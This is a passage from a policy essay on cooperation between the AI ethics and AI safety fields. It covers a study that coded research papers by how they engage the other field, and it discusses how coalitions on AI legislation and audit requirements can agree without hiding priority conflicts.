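| Disengagement | Work within their own field and leave the other field's arguments alone | 3,373 |
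| Compartmentalized coexistence | Place both fields' concerns side by side but avoid the disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | State the disagreements and look for work the fields can do together | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | 32 |

The collection contained 3,555 papers: 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 on safety from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded 19 papers because they couldn't get the full text. An OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each of the others from 1 to 4 on *engagement*, or how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and on *integration*, or how far it combines the two fields' concerns. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high. Disengaged papers, 95.4% of the total, scored low on both, and bridging papers scored high on both. Coexisting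 papers scored high only on integration, and confrontational papers only on engagement.

To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that it had first placed outside disengagement and 100 disengaged papers chosen at random. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where their scores differed from the model's, they then read its reasons and changed their own scores if persuaded. This raised kappa to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration. The lower figures are the better test of the model, because by the second round the coders had read its reasons.

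The random sample was also small. Each paper that the model wrongly classified as disengaged would represent about 34 in the full collection, so a handful of errors could double the number of papers in the other modes. Even then, about nine papers in ten would still be disengaged. The division of the other 163 papers among those modes is less certain, because it depends on distinctions that the human coders and the model often applied differently.

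Ethics papers made up 26 of the 32 cases of confrontation, while safety papers made up 48 of the 72 cases of coexistence and 38 of the 59 cases of bridging. Researchers have more reason to confront a field they think has more money and influence, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their analysis, so these counts don't establish that safety researchers are more willing to cooperate. They also warn that coexistence can be superficial, when authors mention the other field's concerns as cover while keeping their own priorities.

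A second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded the positions taken in the 163 papers on particular risks and safeguards. Of 1,254 entries, 70.9% endorsed the risk or safeguard, 26.3% accepted it only under certain conditions, and 1.4% contested it. No human coder independently checked these entries. If they are roughly right, rejection is rare even among papers that engage with the other field, and the disagreements are mostly about conditions. A synergy mapping that recorded only whether each side supports a safeguard would omit those conditions.

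Discrimination appeared as a risk in 47% of the bridging papers and 35% of the disengaged ones. But methods for measuring or reducing unfairness appeared in 18% to 25% of the papers in the three rarer modes, compared with 30% of the disengaged ones. These differences weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so they may be chance. If they are real, researchers who try to bridge the divide mention discrimination more often but work less on measuring or reducing it.

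Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend critical bridging only for shared research problems, and they don't propose merging the two communities or their philosophies. Their suggestions include joint work on what tests of AI models can prove, who should control open models, and how groups of AI systems behave together. They also want researchers to study safeguards that interfere with each other, citing a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech had made language models biased against marginalised groups.

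They admit they set aside cases where the two fields' goals may be mutually exclusive or zero-sum, so they may have underestimated the value of the other three modes where bridging "might dilute meaningful AI governance". This is a large exclusion because they define the divide as a struggle over scarce resources. Their evidence supports joint research on testing a model, but it can't help a minister choose between two good candidates for the last seat on a panel.

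### Conditions for a safe agreement

A coalition can agree more safely to block a bill than to write one. Its members can block a bill if they all prefer existing law, whose contents they already know, but to write one they have to choose among many possible versions. Five optional clauses allow 32 combinations, and two groups that both want a bill may want different ones. Opposition to the 2025 moratorium fits this pattern because every group that opposed it had a state law to protect.

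The campaign against the Great American AI Act in June 2026 is a less clear case of common ground. Stopping the draft protected state laws on training data and watermarks, but it also gave up, at least for a time, federal audits that some safety advocates wanted. Blocking a bill therefore avoids a priority conflict only if both sides prefer existing law to the bill.

Stressing agreement is also safer if officials won't have to rank harms later. The declaration's signatories want companies to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. A law could require this for every such image, whether a swindler or a political campaign made it. The principle on testing chatbots is less specific, because it covers "other known harms" as well as suicidal thoughts and mental health crises. Someone must decide which other harms to include and how much to test for each one.

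The EU's ban on nudification apps shows why this condition isn't enough. Officials can apply the ban without ranking harms, but it came in the same amendment that postponed the rules for hiring tools. A mapping should therefore cover the whole bill.

Each side should also be able to leave. An organisation can withdraw its name from the declaration or support another text as well. Ekō, for instance, is also listed on a separate joint statement on the AI Now Institute's website, alongside the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Leaving is much harder after a law has passed. When legislators postponed the EU's rules for hiring tools, people who had backed the AI Act because of those rules couldn't withdraw the support that had helped pass its rules for the most capable models.

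Legislators could protect both sides by linking the two sets of rules, so that a delay to one would automatically delay the other. Supporters of the rules for frontier models would then have a strong reason to defend the rules for hiring software. But a shortage of technical standards for hiring software could also delay the frontier rules. Two separate laws would avoid that risk, but each side would have to find a majority for its own.

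Stressing common ground is most likely to hide a choice when one side will appoint the decision-makers, pay for the work or run it. The Future of Life Institute used similar reasoning when it decided not to invite AI companies to the New Orleans meeting. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that at other meetings, corporate interests had come to dominate because of their size and funding.

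The same worry applies to the institute. It chose whom to invite and, according to NBC News's *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*, facilitated the drafting. The meeting's website, Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), credits the institute with a preamble identical to the published one. The institute is also spending up to $8 million on advertisements in a campaign called Protect What's Human, so it can decide which dangers voters hear about most.

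On the other side, a section of the declaration deals with children, families and deceptive chatbots, which an organisation concerned only with extinction would have had little reason to include. The website's list for New Orleans also includes civil rights advocates from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, alongside people from groups that campaign against superintelligence, although the declaration has no principle on discrimination.

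The institute's influence matters more once somebody has to spend money and assign staff. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate body with more than 50 member organisations, coordinates work on policy, technology, markets and public messaging. Its steering committee has five members: the Future of Life Institute; Mila, the AI research institute Bengio founded; the philanthropic Omidyar Network; Project Liberty; and Ergo Impact. None is a union or a civil rights group. The committee could give most of its attention to chatbots and superintelligence without voting against work on hiring software. An outsider could check whether it has done so by comparing the bills its staff work on with the concerns of all its members.

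### Questions to put to a synergy mapping

Anyone mapping synergies can make such choices explicit by stating, for each policy, who decides, what triggers action, what counts as evidence, and what the coalition will drop first if it can't get everything. Mandatory third-party audits, which both camps have called for, are a good test case.

Proposals differ greatly on who decides. In Illinois the developer hires the auditor. The declaration's signatories want independent overseers with authority to prohibit highly autonomous systems. An auditor whom the developer can replace next year doesn't have that authority. Anyone who wants to know what researchers in each field think should also read the field's confrontational papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of 38 bridging papers from AI safety discussed public oversight, a theme that includes audits and incident reporting. Only one of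 the 21 bridging papers from AI ethics did, compared with seven of the 26 confrontational ones. A mapping based only on papers that seek cooperation would miss most of what these ethics researchers wrote about oversight.

What triggers an audit requirement determines whom the audit can help. A company that earns $20 million from hiring software falls outside Illinois's audit requirement, and a law triggered by the use of hiring software would miss a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research. A mapping might list "third-party audits" as one policy that helps both agendas, even though each of these laws would mainly help one.

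Evidence is hard to standardise, partly because statistical significance depends on sample size. Suppose an auditor gives a model 500 CVs from men and 500 equally good ones from women, and the model rejects 50 of the men and 60 of the women. If the model treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would still appear about 31% of the time, so the auditor can't conclude much. With 5,000 CVs from each group and the same rejection rates, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If a law requires statistically significant evidence of bias but sets no minimum sample, a developer could pass the audit just by keeping the test small.

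If a model produces working instructions for a pathogen once in 1,000 attempts, that one success proves it has a dangerous capability. Auditors need a different standard of evidence for discrimination, because one rejected woman doesn't show that a model treats women worse than men.

A bill's timetable often shows which provisions are likely to be given up first. If a law sets a date for catastrophic-risk audits but leaves discrimination audits until an agency has written standards, the discrimination audits are more likely to slip. Lobbyists may also offer to accept one kind of audit if sponsors remove the other. The partners can prepare by agreeing to refuse any such offer, or by deciding what the side that loses its clause will get in return. For example, safety groups that accept a bill without discrimination audits could commit staff and money to a separate bill on hiring software.

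However, naming every conflict early can break up a useful coalition. Suppose partners have five disputes, and raising each one carries an independent 10% risk of driving somebody away. Raising all five would then carry a risk of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of losing at least one partner. Some disputes, such as which state law mattered most to the moratorium's opponents, may never need resolving. People who have won something together may also find it easier to discuss what divides them.

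This is a good argument for delay, as long as nobody else settles the dispute in the meantime. Signatories of the declaration can wait to define "broad scientific consensus" on superintelligence until a legislature is ready to write a ban. They have less reason to put off discussing who should sit on a steering committee, because its members will start making choices at their first meeting.

Partners can also be somewhat candid without ending their alliance. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute published its supplement on the day the declaration came out and remained a supporter. But the supplement only added demands. The other signatories might have been less accommodating if the institute had asked them to put workers' civil rights ahead of the ban on superintelligence.
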